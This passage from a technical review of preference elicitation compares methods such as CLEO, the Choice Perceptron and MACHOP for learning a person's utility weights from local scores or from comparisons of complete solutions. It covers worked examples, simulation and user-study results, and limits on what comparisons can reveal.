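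Local comparisons worked well for about the first ten questions and then fell behind. Comparisons give only an order, so the traveller could rank all four hotel and car settings without showing whether having both was nearly as good as having the hotel alone or nearly as bad as having neither. Part of the shortfall may also come from the test's design. When the program couldn't find a useful comparison, it asked a random one, and replacing the random comparisons with local bound questions put the strategy in the second row of the table. The result still complicates the case for comparisons. They may be easier to answer, as Braziunas and Boutilier also believe, but in these tests they gave the program less information than questions against a gamble did.

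None of the six strategies used anchor comparisons, which are the closest of the four types to the questions in CLEO. So the experiments show that some questions about complete solutions were necessary to eliminate the remaining regret, but not whether plain comparisons of complete solutions would have been enough.

The 2005 paper had tested local bound questions on the same car-rental problem, with the anchor utilities known from the start. Its program began with a rough probability for each local value and asked the question with the highest expected benefit. The average error fell by at least half within 50 questions, while choosing what to ask about at random removed at most 20% of the error in 100 questions. The error started small, though, at about 13% of the best possible utility when the program had little information about the user and just over 2% when it had a good initial guess.

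In both papers the simulated users answered without mistakes. The 2007 program treats every answer as a strict limit, so a single wrong answer can rule out the person's true utility. The program may then report a maximum regret of zero for a solution that isn't the best.

### Who decides on the groups

Both papers also take the list of groups as given, and the 2005 paper calls a suitable grouping a prerequisite. Fixing the neighbours blocks only the interactions on the list. If nobody has noticed that the hotel affects the value of the car, the program's question about the car won't mention the hotel. The traveller will have to imagine one hotel or the other to answer, and the program will have no record of which. Questions about anchors can't correct this. With three separate groups and 000 as the reference, the anchor utilities of 3, 4 and 2 are accurate, but the program recommends 111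 again.

A program could check for a missing interaction by asking about the car twice, once with the central hotel and once without. If the answers differ, the two choices belong in the same group. But 26 attributes form 325 pairs, and even one question per pair would be about eight times as many as most of the 2007 strategies needed to reduce worst-case regret to 0.05. Checking every pair might also miss an interaction between three attributes.

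## Learning weights from comparisons of complete solutions

CLEO treats every combination of up to three basic conditions as a feature that might matter and uses the person's comparisons to work out which ones do, so nobody has to list the groups. It is easier to see how comparisons can produce weights in a simpler learner that can be run by hand.

### Four answers, worked by hand

In the original trip example, the traveller's utility is 3 × train + 4 × centre + 2 × car − 5 × centre × car. The learner isn't given these weights. It starts with a weight of zero on each of four features (train, centre, car, and centre with car) and goes through the traveller's answers in order. If the current weights give the preferred trip the higher total, it keeps them. Otherwise, including when the totals tie, it adds 1 to the weight of every feature that only the preferred trip has and subtracts 1 from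 the weight of every feature that only the rejected trip has.

| Answer | Totals under the current weights | Correction | New weights (train, centre, car, centre with car) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 over 111 | 0 and 0 (tie) | car −1, centre with car −1 | 0, 0, −1, −1 |
| 001 over 000 | −1 and 0 (wrong) | car +1 | 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| 100 over 000 | 0 and 0 (tie) | train +1 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| 010 over 000 | 0 and 0 (tie) | centre +1 | 1, 1, 0, −1 |

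The first answer doesn't show whether the traveller dislikes the car itself or only the car together with the central hotel, so the learner lowers both weights. The next answer shows that the car is fine on its own, so the problem is the combination. The final weights give trip 110 a total of 2 and every other trip 1 or less, so the learner recommends the right trip.

The learner reached this result partly by luck. Its final weights still rate 001 and 000 equally, although the traveller preferred 001. If the learner goes through the same four answers again until its weights fit them all, it ends up with weights of 1, 1, 1 and −2. These weights tie 110 with 101, although 101 is really 2 units worse, because none of the four answers compared the hotel with the car. Asking the traveller to choose between 110 and 101 would break the tie, so it matters a great deal which pairs the program shows.

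### How CLEO fits its weights

Campigotto and colleagues build CLEO's features from basic conditions. A basic condition is either a yes/no attribute, such as having a garden, or a limit on a number, such as being less than a certain distance from the metro. In their experiments, each feature consists of one, two or three conditions that must all hold. The trip would have seven such features. The scheduling and housing tests each start with 40 conditions, which makes 10,700 features, and the simulated person cares about at most nine of them.

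CLEO therefore looks for weights that fit the answers and are mostly zero. After each answer, it solves this problem:

minimize |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ| + C × (ξ₁² + ξ₂² + … + ξₙ²)

subject to u(preferred) − u(rejected) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for each answer i, with every ξᵢ at least 0

The preferred solution should score at least 1 higher than the rejected one. If it doesn't, CLEO penalizes the square of the shortfall, ξ. CLEO also penalizes the absolute size of every weight, which tends to push the weights of unneeded features to exactly zero. The number C sets how heavily CLEO penalizes shortfalls relative to weights. C is 1 in the first round, and after that CLEO chooses it by fitting weights to some of the answers and checking how well they predict the rest.

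With the four trip features, the four answers and C = 1, the solution is 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, half the weights the simple learner found. The total penalty for the weights and misfits is 3.25. The weights 1, 1, 1 and −2 have no misfits, but their penalty is 5. Giving the car a positive weight adds a lot to the penalty because the weight for "centre with car" then has to fall by the same amount to keep 110 ahead of 111. So CLEO leaves the car's weight at zero and gets one answer wrong. It also treats contradictory answers as misfits to keep small.

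The example is easier than CLEO's real task because it includes only the interaction that matters. With all seven features, a dislike of combining a car with a train could also explain why the traveller rejected 111.

### Choosing the next pair

A full run goes like this:

1. The person compares three random solutions that meet all the hard constraints. Campigotto and colleagues count this as two comparisons.
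2. CLEO fits the weights to the answers so far.
3. A solver finds the best allowed solution under those weights, and CLEO recommends it. If the person is happy with it, the run ends.
4. If not, the solver looks for the best solution that has at least one of the weighted features the recommendation lacks.
5. CLEO fills in at random, in both solutions, any attributes that appear in neither the weighted features nor the hard constraints.
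6. The person says which of the two solutions is better, and CLEO goes back to step 2.

The solver uses Max-SMT (maximum satisfiability modulo theories), which can handle yes/no choices and arithmetic together, for instance when the price of a house depends on its size and location. It always finds the best solution for the learned weights, though this may not be the best one for the person.

Step 4 keeps the two solutions from being near-copies. Suppose CLEO has learned that the buyer values a garden and a nearby metro station. If the best house under the current weights has neither, the other house must have at least one. Step 5 helps find preferences that CLEO has missed. If nearby shops have no weight yet, they appear at random. If the buyer cares about them, the buyer's choices will start to show it.

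One of the two solutions is always the current favourite. Campigotto and colleagues argue that people find it annoying to compare bad options, and that CLEO needs accurate weights only for the solutions near the top. For example, a house buyer who would never live beside a motorway doesn't need to rank the houses next to one.

### What the simulations found

Campigotto and colleagues drew the simulated users' random errors, one for each solution, from a normal distribution. This gives the *probit* model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

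P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and σ² is the variance of each error, which the researchers set to 10. The user picks the better solution 67% of the time if the two are 2 units apart, 87% of the time at 5 units and 99% at 10.

The researchers describe these errors as comparable in size to the utilities. But they drew the weights from 1 to 100, so a typical soft constraint is worth about 50 units, and a mistake is usually very unlikely when two solutions differ by that much. In effect, they tested CLEO on people who make mistakes almost only when the two solutions are about equally good.

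Kolb (2016), in *Learning Constraints and Optimization Criteria*, used a harsher test on a smaller problem, choosing areas of a city for home, work and school. Kolb's program first finds logical rules that hold in some of the examples, such as "the school is in the area where the person works", and then learns their weights from comparisons. Kolb reversed some of the answers at random, however far apart the options were. The program still ranked most pairs correctly with a substantial share of answers reversed, though there were only 18 possible options. Errors affected it less when it had more answers, even if the same proportion were wrong.

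In CLEO's scheduling test, the median utility loss reached zero after fewer than 35 comparisons in the smaller cases and after 64 with nine soft constraints. With nine, it was already within 5.5% after 40. In the housing test, which had 15 attributes and ten hard constraints, the median loss reached zero after 22 comparisons with three soft constraints and after 69 with nine.

These are medians over 400 runs, so a zero means only that at least half the runs had found the best solution. In the housing test with three soft constraints, the interquartile range was 70.8% when the median reached zero. Losses can't be negative, so in a quarter of the runs the recommended house was still at least 70.8% worse than the best one. After 40 comparisons, it was still at least 45.4% worse in a quarter of the runs.

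Campigotto and colleagues traced this to runs in which further answers didn't help, because CLEO couldn't find pairs informative enough to make up for poor early choices. In the abstract they list recovery from such choices as one of CLEO's strengths, which is true of the typical run but not of these. One possible reason the easiest case had this problem is that it has only three soft constraints, so missing one loses a large part of the total.

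### The comparison with Guo and Sanner's method

Campigotto and colleagues also compared CLEO with a *Bayesian* method that Guo and Sanner published in 2010. This method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it after each answer. Ideally, it would then ask the question expected to improve the recommendation most, but checking every possible pair takes too long, even with only 20 options. The larger tests therefore used a shortcut, which pairs the current favourite with the solution that would cause the largest expected loss if it were wrongly passed over.

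The problems had only yes/no attributes and no hard constraints. The table gives medians over 200 runs.

| Attributes | Possible solutions | CLEO | Guo and Sanner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | no loss after 7 comparisons | no loss after 9 comparisons |
| 10 | 1,024 | no loss after 25 comparisons | loss above 10% after 50 |
| 15 | 32,768 | loss below 1% after 38 comparisons | loss above 22.3% after 50 |

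For scale, it takes at least ten yes/no answers to tell 1,024 solutions apart, so 25 noisy answers is a good result.

The comparison with Guo and Sanner's method is less informative than it looks, because the two methods make different assumptions. Theirs uses the additive model, but the simulated users valued combinations of up to three attributes. The additive model could still have recommended the right solution, since some set of additive weights makes any given solution the best. But it can't fit all the users' answers, and the ones it can't fit may lead it to the wrong weights. The test therefore mostly shows that allowing for interactions helps when they exist.

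A later experiment supports this reading. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016) compared Guo and Sanner's Bayesian method with a new method related to CLEO, using simulated users whose utility was additive. When the users cared about every attribute, the two methods found equally good solutions, although Guo and Sanner's took much longer to compute. When the users cared about only a few attributes, the new method needed fewer questions, probably because it penalizes large weights.

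### Better pairs and larger sets

The new method, *set-wise max-margin learning*, deals with the problem at the end of the trip example, where the traveller's four answers fit one set of weights that makes 110 the best trip and another that makes 101 the best. The program fits two or more sets of weights at once. Each set has to fit the answers so far, and its best solution must clearly beat the other sets' best solutions under its own weights. The program then shows the person these best solutions. When there are two, it tries to find a pair that splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half. In the trip example, it could ask the traveller to compare 110 and 101, the comparison that was missing.

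Teso and colleagues tested this on choosing a computer from more than 700,000 possible configurations. It took 50 to 70 comparisons on average to find one within 10% of the best. They note that a shop could reduce the number of comparisons by offering fewer configurations.

They also varied how many options the program showed at once. With three or four, it needed fewer rounds, but the user had to compare every pair in the set. Showing two at a time worked best when measured by the number of pairs compared. Teso and colleagues expect the user's real effort to fall between the number of rounds and the number of pairs, since a person who looks at four computers doesn't have to make six separate comparisons.

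Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, went back to something much closer to the learner worked by hand above. Their *Choice Perceptron* makes this correction after every answer:

new weights = old weights + η × (features of the chosen solution − features of the rejected one)

Here η is the step size, which was 1 in the trip example. The main difference is that the Choice Perceptron also makes the correction when its weights already predicted the right answer. If it shows more than two solutions, it subtracts the average features of all the rejected ones.

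One of the solutions it shows is the current favourite. For a pair, it picks the other one by maximizing

(1 − γ) × utility under the current weights + γ × distance from the favourite, with γ = 1/t in round t

In the first round only distance counts, so the person sees two very different solutions. By the tenth round, distance has a weight of 0.1, and the pair usually consists of two solutions that the program rates highly.

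Dragone and colleagues also prove a guarantee, which CLEO lacks. They measure how much worse the better of the two displayed solutions is than the person's best solution, averaged over all rounds so far. After T rounds, the expected average is below a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so asking four times as many questions should halve the limit. The guarantee allows for mistakes, as long as the person is more likely to choose a better solution than a worse one. It also requires that utility is a weighted sum of the features provided and that the questions remain informative. They argue that their way of choosing pairs nearly always keeps the questions informative, but they don't prove it.

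In simulations, the Choice Perceptron did about as well as or better than set-wise max-margin learning, and ran faster. It could also handle a travel-planning problem that would have been too slow for the older method. The task was to plan a route among ten cities, with 127 features covering things such as the number of days in each place, the activities available and the cost. Showing three routes at a time led to clearly better results than showing two. Showing four helped for about 40 rounds and then made results worse, which Dragone and colleagues think was because the solver ran out of time. They add that larger solutions are harder for people to compare, so they recommend small sets for problems like this one. This difficulty matters because people are supposed to be able to judge complete solutions, such as a full travel plan, quickly.

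### Learning from ratings of whole solutions

The older method of Rossi and Sperduti, which uses ratings, also makes a small correction after each example. Khatib and colleagues describe a version for schedules, in which every limit on a duration or a gap between activities has a curve that gives a local score to each possible length of time. The worst-part rule combines these scores. Each curve has a single peak, so it can express a preference such as "about an hour".

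The program begins by giving everything the top score of 1. For each rated schedule, it predicts the rating, compares it with the real one, and uses gradient descent to adjust the curves slightly and reduce the error. Most of the adjustment goes to the part with the lowest predicted score, because that part determines the schedule's rating.

The program learned from 500 to 700 rated schedules in each test. On schedules it hadn't seen, its predictions were off by an average of 0.004 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. These predictions are very accurate, but a real expert's ratings would be harder to predict. The test ratings contained no errors and came from random problems with the same kind of curves that the program was fitting.

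Five hundred ratings is also a lot to ask for, since a team that rated one plan a day would need more than a year. CLEO needed a tenth of that number, but its task was easier in one respect because it only had to find the best solution, while the rating method learned to predict how good any schedule would be.

### Testing the learners on people

Recent work has concentrated on choosing better pairs. Foschini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Defresne, Mandi and Guns that takes into account the uncertainty in each solution's estimated utility. It fits the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the person's answers most probable. According to Foschini and colleagues, its drawback is that it relies on a large set of solutions computed in advance.

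Foschini and colleagues improved the Choice Perceptron and, unusually for this field, tested both versions on people. Their solutions are explanations of single steps in a Sudoku. Each explanation highlights some digits already in the grid and some rules that together force the digit in one cell. A step usually has several possible explanations, and the shortest isn't always the clearest. In one example, an explanation with eight digits and one rule is easier to follow than one with four digits and three rules. The program describes each explanation by 12 features, such as the number of column rules it uses, and learns how much each feature adds to the difficulty.

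On this task, after a few rounds, the original Choice Perceptron often showed an alternative explanation that was no better than the favourite on any feature. The answer was then obvious, so the program learned very little from it. The new version, MACHOP, requires the alternative to be better on at least one feature. It also rescales the features so that those with large values don't dominate the corrections. When it searches for an alternative that differs from the favourite, it gives extra weight to features that seem to have influenced earlier choices and to features it has rarely tested.

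In simulations with 100 questions, the simulated users gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, no matter how different the two explanations were. Foschini and colleagues chose this rule because they think real people make mistakes all the time. The average Sudoku explanation was three times as difficult as the best one for that user with the Choice Perceptron, and 1.4 times as difficult with MACHOP. In logic-grid puzzles, where the solver matches houses, streets and ghosts using a list of clues, the average fell from 4.8 times as difficult as the best explanation to 1.9 times. The medians in Foschini and colleagues' extended version are much closer together, at 1.88 and 1.58 times, so a few very bad runs account for much of the improvement.

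Thirty people then used both programs on Sudokus, answering up to 50 questions for each. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, the researchers tested the learned weights on a new puzzle with 56 steps. For each step, the participant chose between the program's explanation and the shortest one, or said they had no preference.

| Questions answered | Preferred MACHOP | Preferred the shortest | Preferred the Choice Perceptron | Preferred the shortest |
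|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

When the pairs were chosen well, about 30 comparisons were enough to learn weights that most people liked, and the weights also worked on a puzzle that wasn't used during learning. This is much stronger evidence than the simulations because it didn't require assuming how people make mistakes or that their preferences fit the model.

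After ten questions, however, both programs did worse than simply choosing the shortest explanation, which requires no questions. The Choice Perceptron also got worse between 30 and 50 questions. Foschini and colleagues suspect that it kept showing explanations too similar to the one it currently ranked highest and fitted its weights too closely to the answers.

The results also varied widely between participants. After 50 questions, individual participants chose MACHOP's explanation in 45% to 93% of the steps. For the Choice Perceptron, the range was 0% to 91%. But from 30 questions on, no participant chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's.

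The task was easier than CLEO's because the researchers supplied all 12 features and the program didn't have to discover any interactions between them. The solutions were also small. Each participant judged about 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes, or 7 to 14 seconds per pair, including time spent waiting for the program. People can compare two highlighted Sudoku grids that quickly, but comparing two week-long travel plans would probably take much longer.

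## What comparisons of complete solutions leave undetermined

When the traveller prefers trip 110 to trip 001, the program learns that the train and the central hotel together are worth more than the car. It learns nothing about either one alone. The traveller may like both, or may like trains enough to put up with a hotel they would rather avoid. As a formula, the answer is a single inequality:

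w(train) + w(centre) − w(car) > 0

In every comparison, a feature that both trips have drops out, so *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) defines a question as the difference between two options' features. Each further answer adds an inequality. Together, the inequalities can rule out most sets of weights, but they can't narrow them down to one, even for a trip this small.

Suppose the traveller compares every trip with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and never makes a mistake. The true weights are 3, 4, 2 and −5 (for train, centre, car, and centre with car). The weights 10, 11, 2 and −12 fit all 28 answers equally well:

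| Weights | 110 | 101 | 010 | 111 | 100 | 001 | 011 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 2, −5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 11, 2, −12 | 21 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A train is worth one and a half cars under the first set and five cars under the second. Comparing one train with three cars would show which set fits the traveller better, but no trip contains three cars. A feature with many possible values, such as the price, would help, because the program could vary it until the traveller's preference switched.

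### The scale of the weights

Doubling every weight does not change any answer. CLEO uses a target lead of 1 unit for the preferred solution over the rejected one, but that number is a convention. A target of 10 would give weights ten times as large if the penalties were adjusted to match.

So the program can find the traveller's best trip but can't determine whether a loss of 3 units is serious. It also can't meaningfully add the utilities of two people travelling together. Researchers usually fix the scale arbitrarily, for example by making each person's weights sum to 1. This is harmless for one person, but averaging such weights over a group assumes that everyone has the same total amount at stake, which no comparison can confirm.

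People contradict themselves more often when two options are close, but a program can use the frequency of these mistakes to work out the size of the difference only if it already knows how large the person's errors are. In the probit model from CLEO's simulations, the user picks the better solution 67% of the time when the two are 2 units apart. If all the utilities and the typical error double, the figure is still 67%. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, notes that choices reveal only differences in utility, and that the scale remains unknown.

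*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for models that estimate both the average utility of an option and its spread. It fixes the scale by adding judgements of single options, namely how likely each one is to exceed two fixed thresholds, but this brings back a coarse form of scoring. Known margins can also fix the scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the example of comparing A with B, B with C and A with C. The utility differences cancel when the three comparisons are combined, which leaves only the margins and the scale, so the program can solve for the scale unless the margins cancel too.

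Other explanations are harder to exclude. If the traveller chooses trip 110 over trip 101 in 67% of comparisons, they may slightly prefer it, strongly prefer it but read the details carelessly, or tend to pick whichever trip comes first. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that any set of utilities can fit any set of choice frequencies if the program allows for both inattention and such habits. More answers of the same kind don't help. Swapping the order of the trips would expose a habit of picking the first, but not a habit of picking the more familiar destination.

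### Features that always occur together

Suppose a travel agency sells the train and the central hotel only as a package. Every trip has both or neither, so comparisons can reveal only their combined value of 7. The train could be worth 3 and the hotel 4, or the train −1 and the hotel 8. The split doesn't affect which trip someone prefers until the agency starts selling the train separately.

Near-packages cause a milder version of the problem. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives an error bound for weights that a program learns from pairs it didn't choose, when the distribution of the person's errors is known. The bound depends on how much the least-varying combination of features varies across the pairs (the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences). If that variation halves, the program needs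 twice as many answers for the same bound, and if it falls to zero, no number of answers is enough.

The choice of questions can also leave preferences undetermined. If the program only compares train trips with other train trips, it can't learn how much the person likes travelling by train. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point about language models, where the comparisons may pair poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. The learned utility will still assign a number to each, but the answers give no basis for comparing a poem's number with that of a piece of code.

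CLEO's scheduling test contains a built-in example. Its 40 basic conditions include "job B starts before job A ends" and the exact opposite, and every schedule meets one of the two. A weight of 10 on the first therefore has the same effect on comparisons as a weight of −10 on the second. Even the simulated user's own weights are only one of several equivalent descriptions of what that user wants. (Overlapping groups of choices allow similar shifts, as the section on local scores showed.)

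### Features missing from the model

The traveller prefers 001 to 000 and 110 to 111. An additive learner can't fit both answers, because the first requires a positive weight for the car and the second a negative one.

The learner can't distinguish this from a mistake by the traveller. If it tolerates errors, it compromises, for example by giving the car a weight of zero. Repeating the two questions would help to tell the cases apart, since a slip, unlike a real interaction, will probably disappear the second time.

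Some missing features never produce a contradiction. If all the central hotels in the catalogue are in old buildings, and the traveller loves old buildings, a learner with no feature for building age will attribute the preference to the central location. Its predictions will be right until the catalogue includes a modern hotel in the centre.

CLEO reduces this risk by considering thousands of combinations, but it can only combine the basic conditions it starts with, whose thresholds are already set. If the condition is "less than 1 km from the metro" and the buyer's real limit is 500 m, no combination of the starting conditions will express that limit exactly.

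### Finding the best solution without learning the weights

Much of this missing information doesn't matter if the program only has to recommend one trip. The simple learner in the previous section picked the right trip with weights of 1, 1, 0 and −1, even though they give the car no value of its own and make the hotel worth no more than the train. These weights also order 19 of the 28 pairs correctly and tie the other nine.

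Four comparisons are enough to prove that 110 is the best trip, assuming that the four features are the right ones and the answers are correct. The traveller has to prefer 110 to 010, 100, 101 and 111. The first two answers show that the train and the hotel have positive weights. The third shows that the hotel is worth more than the car, and the fourth shows that adding a car to a trip with a central hotel makes it worse. So 110 is also better than the three trips the traveller hasn't compared it with.

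Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, describe the same gap in auctions. A collector will pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 for anything less, and the only other bidder will pay at most $50 for the whole set. The auctioneer can give everything to the collector without knowing what either would pay for any particular part. In another example, a buyer wants any matching pair of shoes, or else one particular collection with a single shoe from each pair. With 20 pairs, a program that asks about one bundle at a time needs more than half a million questions on average to learn exactly what the buyer wants, although dividing the shoes well between two such buyers takes far fewer.

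Campigotto and colleagues give an example in which a rough model is enough. A person objects to a solution only if it meets three conditions at once. A program that models the person as objecting to the first condition alone will avoid solutions that meet that condition, but it will still recommend one of the person's favourite solutions.

The trouble starts when the menu changes. Suppose 110 sells out. The weights 1, 1, 0 and −1 now give a total of 1 to each of four trips:

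| Trip | Learned total | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 010 | 1 | 4 |
| 111 | 1 | 4 |
| 101 | 1 | 5 |

With a random choice among them, the traveller loses 1 unit on average and 2 at worst. The four comparisons that prove 110 best don't help either, because any of these four trips could still be the second choice. The program would have to ask more questions, and a program that keeps only one set of weights may not detect that it needs to. These weights at least produce a visible tie, but slightly different ones could have put 100 first without any sign that the order was uncertain.

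*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) argues for learning a full preference model, even though this requires asking more than a single recommendation does, because the person's favourite may be unavailable or their preferences may change. A larger menu can cause a different problem. If a traveller's mood about driving varies from day to day, all the car trips become more or less appealing together, which affects how often one of them is chosen when the menu includes several. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), comparing pairs can't reveal such links even in principle, and the program has to ask for the best of three.

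### How much one answer can carry

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. It carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the program already assigns a 90% probability to one answer, the traveller's choice carries less than half a bit on average.

A score on a k-point scale carries at most log₂ k bits. For a scale from 0 to 10, that is about 3.5 bits, as much as three or four comparisons. Someone who gives everything a 6, 7 or 8 supplies at most 1.6 bits per score. The calculation is the same for parts and complete solutions, so it favours scoring over comparing but doesn't show whether it is better to ask people about parts or complete solutions.

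In CLEO's hardest scheduling test, the simulated user cared about nine of the 10,700 possible combinations of conditions. There are about 2¹⁰² ways to choose nine from 10,700, so identifying the right nine takes about 102 bits, even without their weights. CLEO typically needed 64 comparisons, which by the same arithmetic supply at most 64 bits, so the comparisons alone can't have determined which nine mattered.

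The figure of 102 bits is rough because many of the combinations are impossible or redundant. For example, no schedule can have job A finish before job B starts and job B finish before job A starts. Removing combinations that conflict or repeat each other within a pair of jobs leaves 8,810, but specifying nine of those still takes about 99 bits. Some different sets of nine may also rank all the schedules the same way, which would lower the figure further.

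Finding the best schedule takes much less information than identifying the nine soft constraints. Five jobs form ten pairs, and in each pair either the first job finishes before the second starts, the second finishes before the first starts, or they overlap. That gives at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 relevant patterns, so identifying one takes less than 16 bits. Sixty-four comparisons are therefore plenty for finding the best schedule, but too few to identify the constraints except by luck. CLEO may have succeeded in this test without recovering the user's utility.

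### How many comparisons locate the weights

For someone who never makes a mistake, Ge and colleagues prove that a program can locate m weights to within ε using a number of comparisons proportional to

m × log(√m / ε)

The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and ε is the straight-line distance between the learned weights and the true ones. The method is a binary search along one direction at a time. The program builds a pair of options so that the choice between them shows which half of the remaining range contains the weights, then discards the other half. When the range is small enough, it moves on to the next direction.

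For six weights and ε = 0.05, ideal halving takes about five questions in each of five directions, or 25 in total. Ten times the precision would add only about 17 questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that every method needs a number of questions at least proportional to m × log(1/ε), so there is little room to improve on halving. It also shows that the additive structure is essential, because the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of features if the only assumption is that more of each good thing is never worse.

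The result depends on the program being able to build any pair. Yes/no choices don't allow that, which is why all 28 comparisons left the traveller's weights undetermined. A program can still find the best solution in such cases. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) proves that roughly n² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for any collection of solutions built from n yes/no features with additive weights. The paper's program asks for a ranking of a random sample of solutions, then discards every solution that this ranking proves can't beat the best one in the sample. Each round removes at least half of the remaining solutions on average, though the computing time can still be enormous. In one of the paper's problems, which involves cutting a network in two, no number of comparisons reveals the weights, even up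 to scale.

Mistakes increase the number of questions needed, by an amount that depends on where they happen. If the person answers wrongly at a fixed rate η, the number grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)², according to a result cited in *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise* (2020). This factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. When only s of d weights matter, the same paper gives the formula s × (ln d + ln(1/ε)), multiplied by the same factor. With 9 weights out of 10,700 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 110 questions before accounting for errors, though the formula leaves out a constant and assumes that pairs can be built freely. Because the formula depends on d only through its logarithm, CLEO can consider thousands of irrelevant combinations without asking thousands of questions.

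People probably make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, and binary search is designed to find such pairs. *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2023) reports that with this kind of error, the number of questions grows as a power of 1/ε instead of its logarithm. Ge and colleagues handle such mistakes by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. Their guarantee isn't practical for a very unreliable person. If someone picks the best possible option over the worst only 73% of the time, the guarantee requires hundreds of thousands of repeats of each question for six weights and ε = 0.05. People would also remember their first answer, so their repeated answers wouldn't be independent.

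Zilberstein and colleagues compared several methods on simulated users with six weights. The method of Ge and colleagues was among the fastest when users answered without errors, needing about as many questions as their own method. It deteriorated more than the other methods when users made errors, and theirs then had 30% less error. Their method first removes weights that conflict with the answers, then uses a version of the sample-and-discard procedure.

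They also tried it on 26 people, who compared possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts. Each result listed six figures, such as the life-years gained per donor and the share of waiting patients who survive a year. People needed an average of 40 comparisons, with a range of 17 to 74, to reach ε = 0.05. The learned weights then predicted 75.8% of each person's answers to ten new random comparisons, or 80% excluding those that people said were too close to call. The 0.05 applies to an ideal person with additive preferences, so the 75.8% is a better measure of how well the program had learned these people's preferences. It excludes those who gave up, after about eight questions on average.

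### What each method takes for granted

| | Asking for missing local scores (Gelain and colleagues) | Comparing complete solutions (CLEO) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Somebody has listed the choices and constraints, and only scores are missing | Somebody has listed the attributes, hard constraints and basic conditions, and the program finds the combinations that matter |
| Scale | The person uses one scale for every part | The person needs no scale, and the weights have no unit |
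| Errors | None | Random, and in the simulations mostly between close solutions |
| Stability | Each score stays the same throughout | One fixed utility lies behind all the answers |
| Guarantee | The recommended solution is the best if the scores are right | None after a limited number of answers |
| New menu | Old scores still hold, and the program knows which ones are missing | Old weights still apply, but may be accurate only for solutions like the old favourites |

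The last row shows an advantage of the local method. In the worst-part example, the program stopped without a score for "neither central hotel nor car". If 110 sold out, it could work out that trip 100 could be worth anything from 0 to 0.8, and which question would settle the value. A program that uses comparisons can do something similar if it keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers, but CLEO keeps only one. Zilberstein and colleagues prepare for new menus by asking about hypothetical results, which may be impossible to achieve with any current policy. This makes the weights more widely useful, but it means that people no longer see only options they could actually have, as they do with CLEO.

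Both methods assume stable preferences, and so does most of the theory. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) states the usual version as its first assumption, that the person has one true utility function and answers without error. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, show how a search can fail without it. They used binary search to find a number describing how much a decision-maker cares about the worst-off group compared with the total harm. Their respondents were four language models, and the search needed ten questions or fewer on average. In a disaster-relief scenario, the models' answers indicated concern mainly with total harm when the search began at that end of the range, and more concern with the worst-off when it began at the other. Each search produced a precise number, so the effect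 of the starting point was visible only after running the search from both ends.

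## Do people compare more reliably than they score?

A traveller who scores a trip out of 10 has to decide what a 7 means, but doesn't have to do this when choosing between two trips. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) make the usual case for comparisons, arguing that numbers are an unnatural way to express liking, that scores drift with a person's mood, and that comparisons are easier to give and more consistent over time. Their user study couldn't test these claims because it used only comparisons (pairs, rankings or clusters).

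### How accurate comparisons need to be

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, worked out when comparing gives better estimates. Suppose there are d items, each with a true quality between −B and B. A score is the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the person adds a random error with standard deviation σ_o to the difference between two qualities, then picks whichever item comes out ahead. With n answers spread evenly, the best method's expected squared error per item, for the least favourable set of qualities, is

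scoring: σ_c² × d/n

comparing: between 0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), the chance of judging the two most different items correctly times the chance of judging them incorrectly. Both lines contain d/n, so which format is better depends only on the errors and the range of qualities. Comparing is sure to be better if σ_c² is above 5σ_o²/κ², and scoring is sure to be better if σ_c² is below 0.0008κσ_o².

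Unfortunately, these limits are so far apart that almost any real task falls between them. If B and σ_o are both 1, for example, κ is 0.022, and comparing is sure to do better only if σ_c is above about 100, which is 50 times the whole range of qualities. Scoring is sure to do better only if σ_c is below about 0.004.

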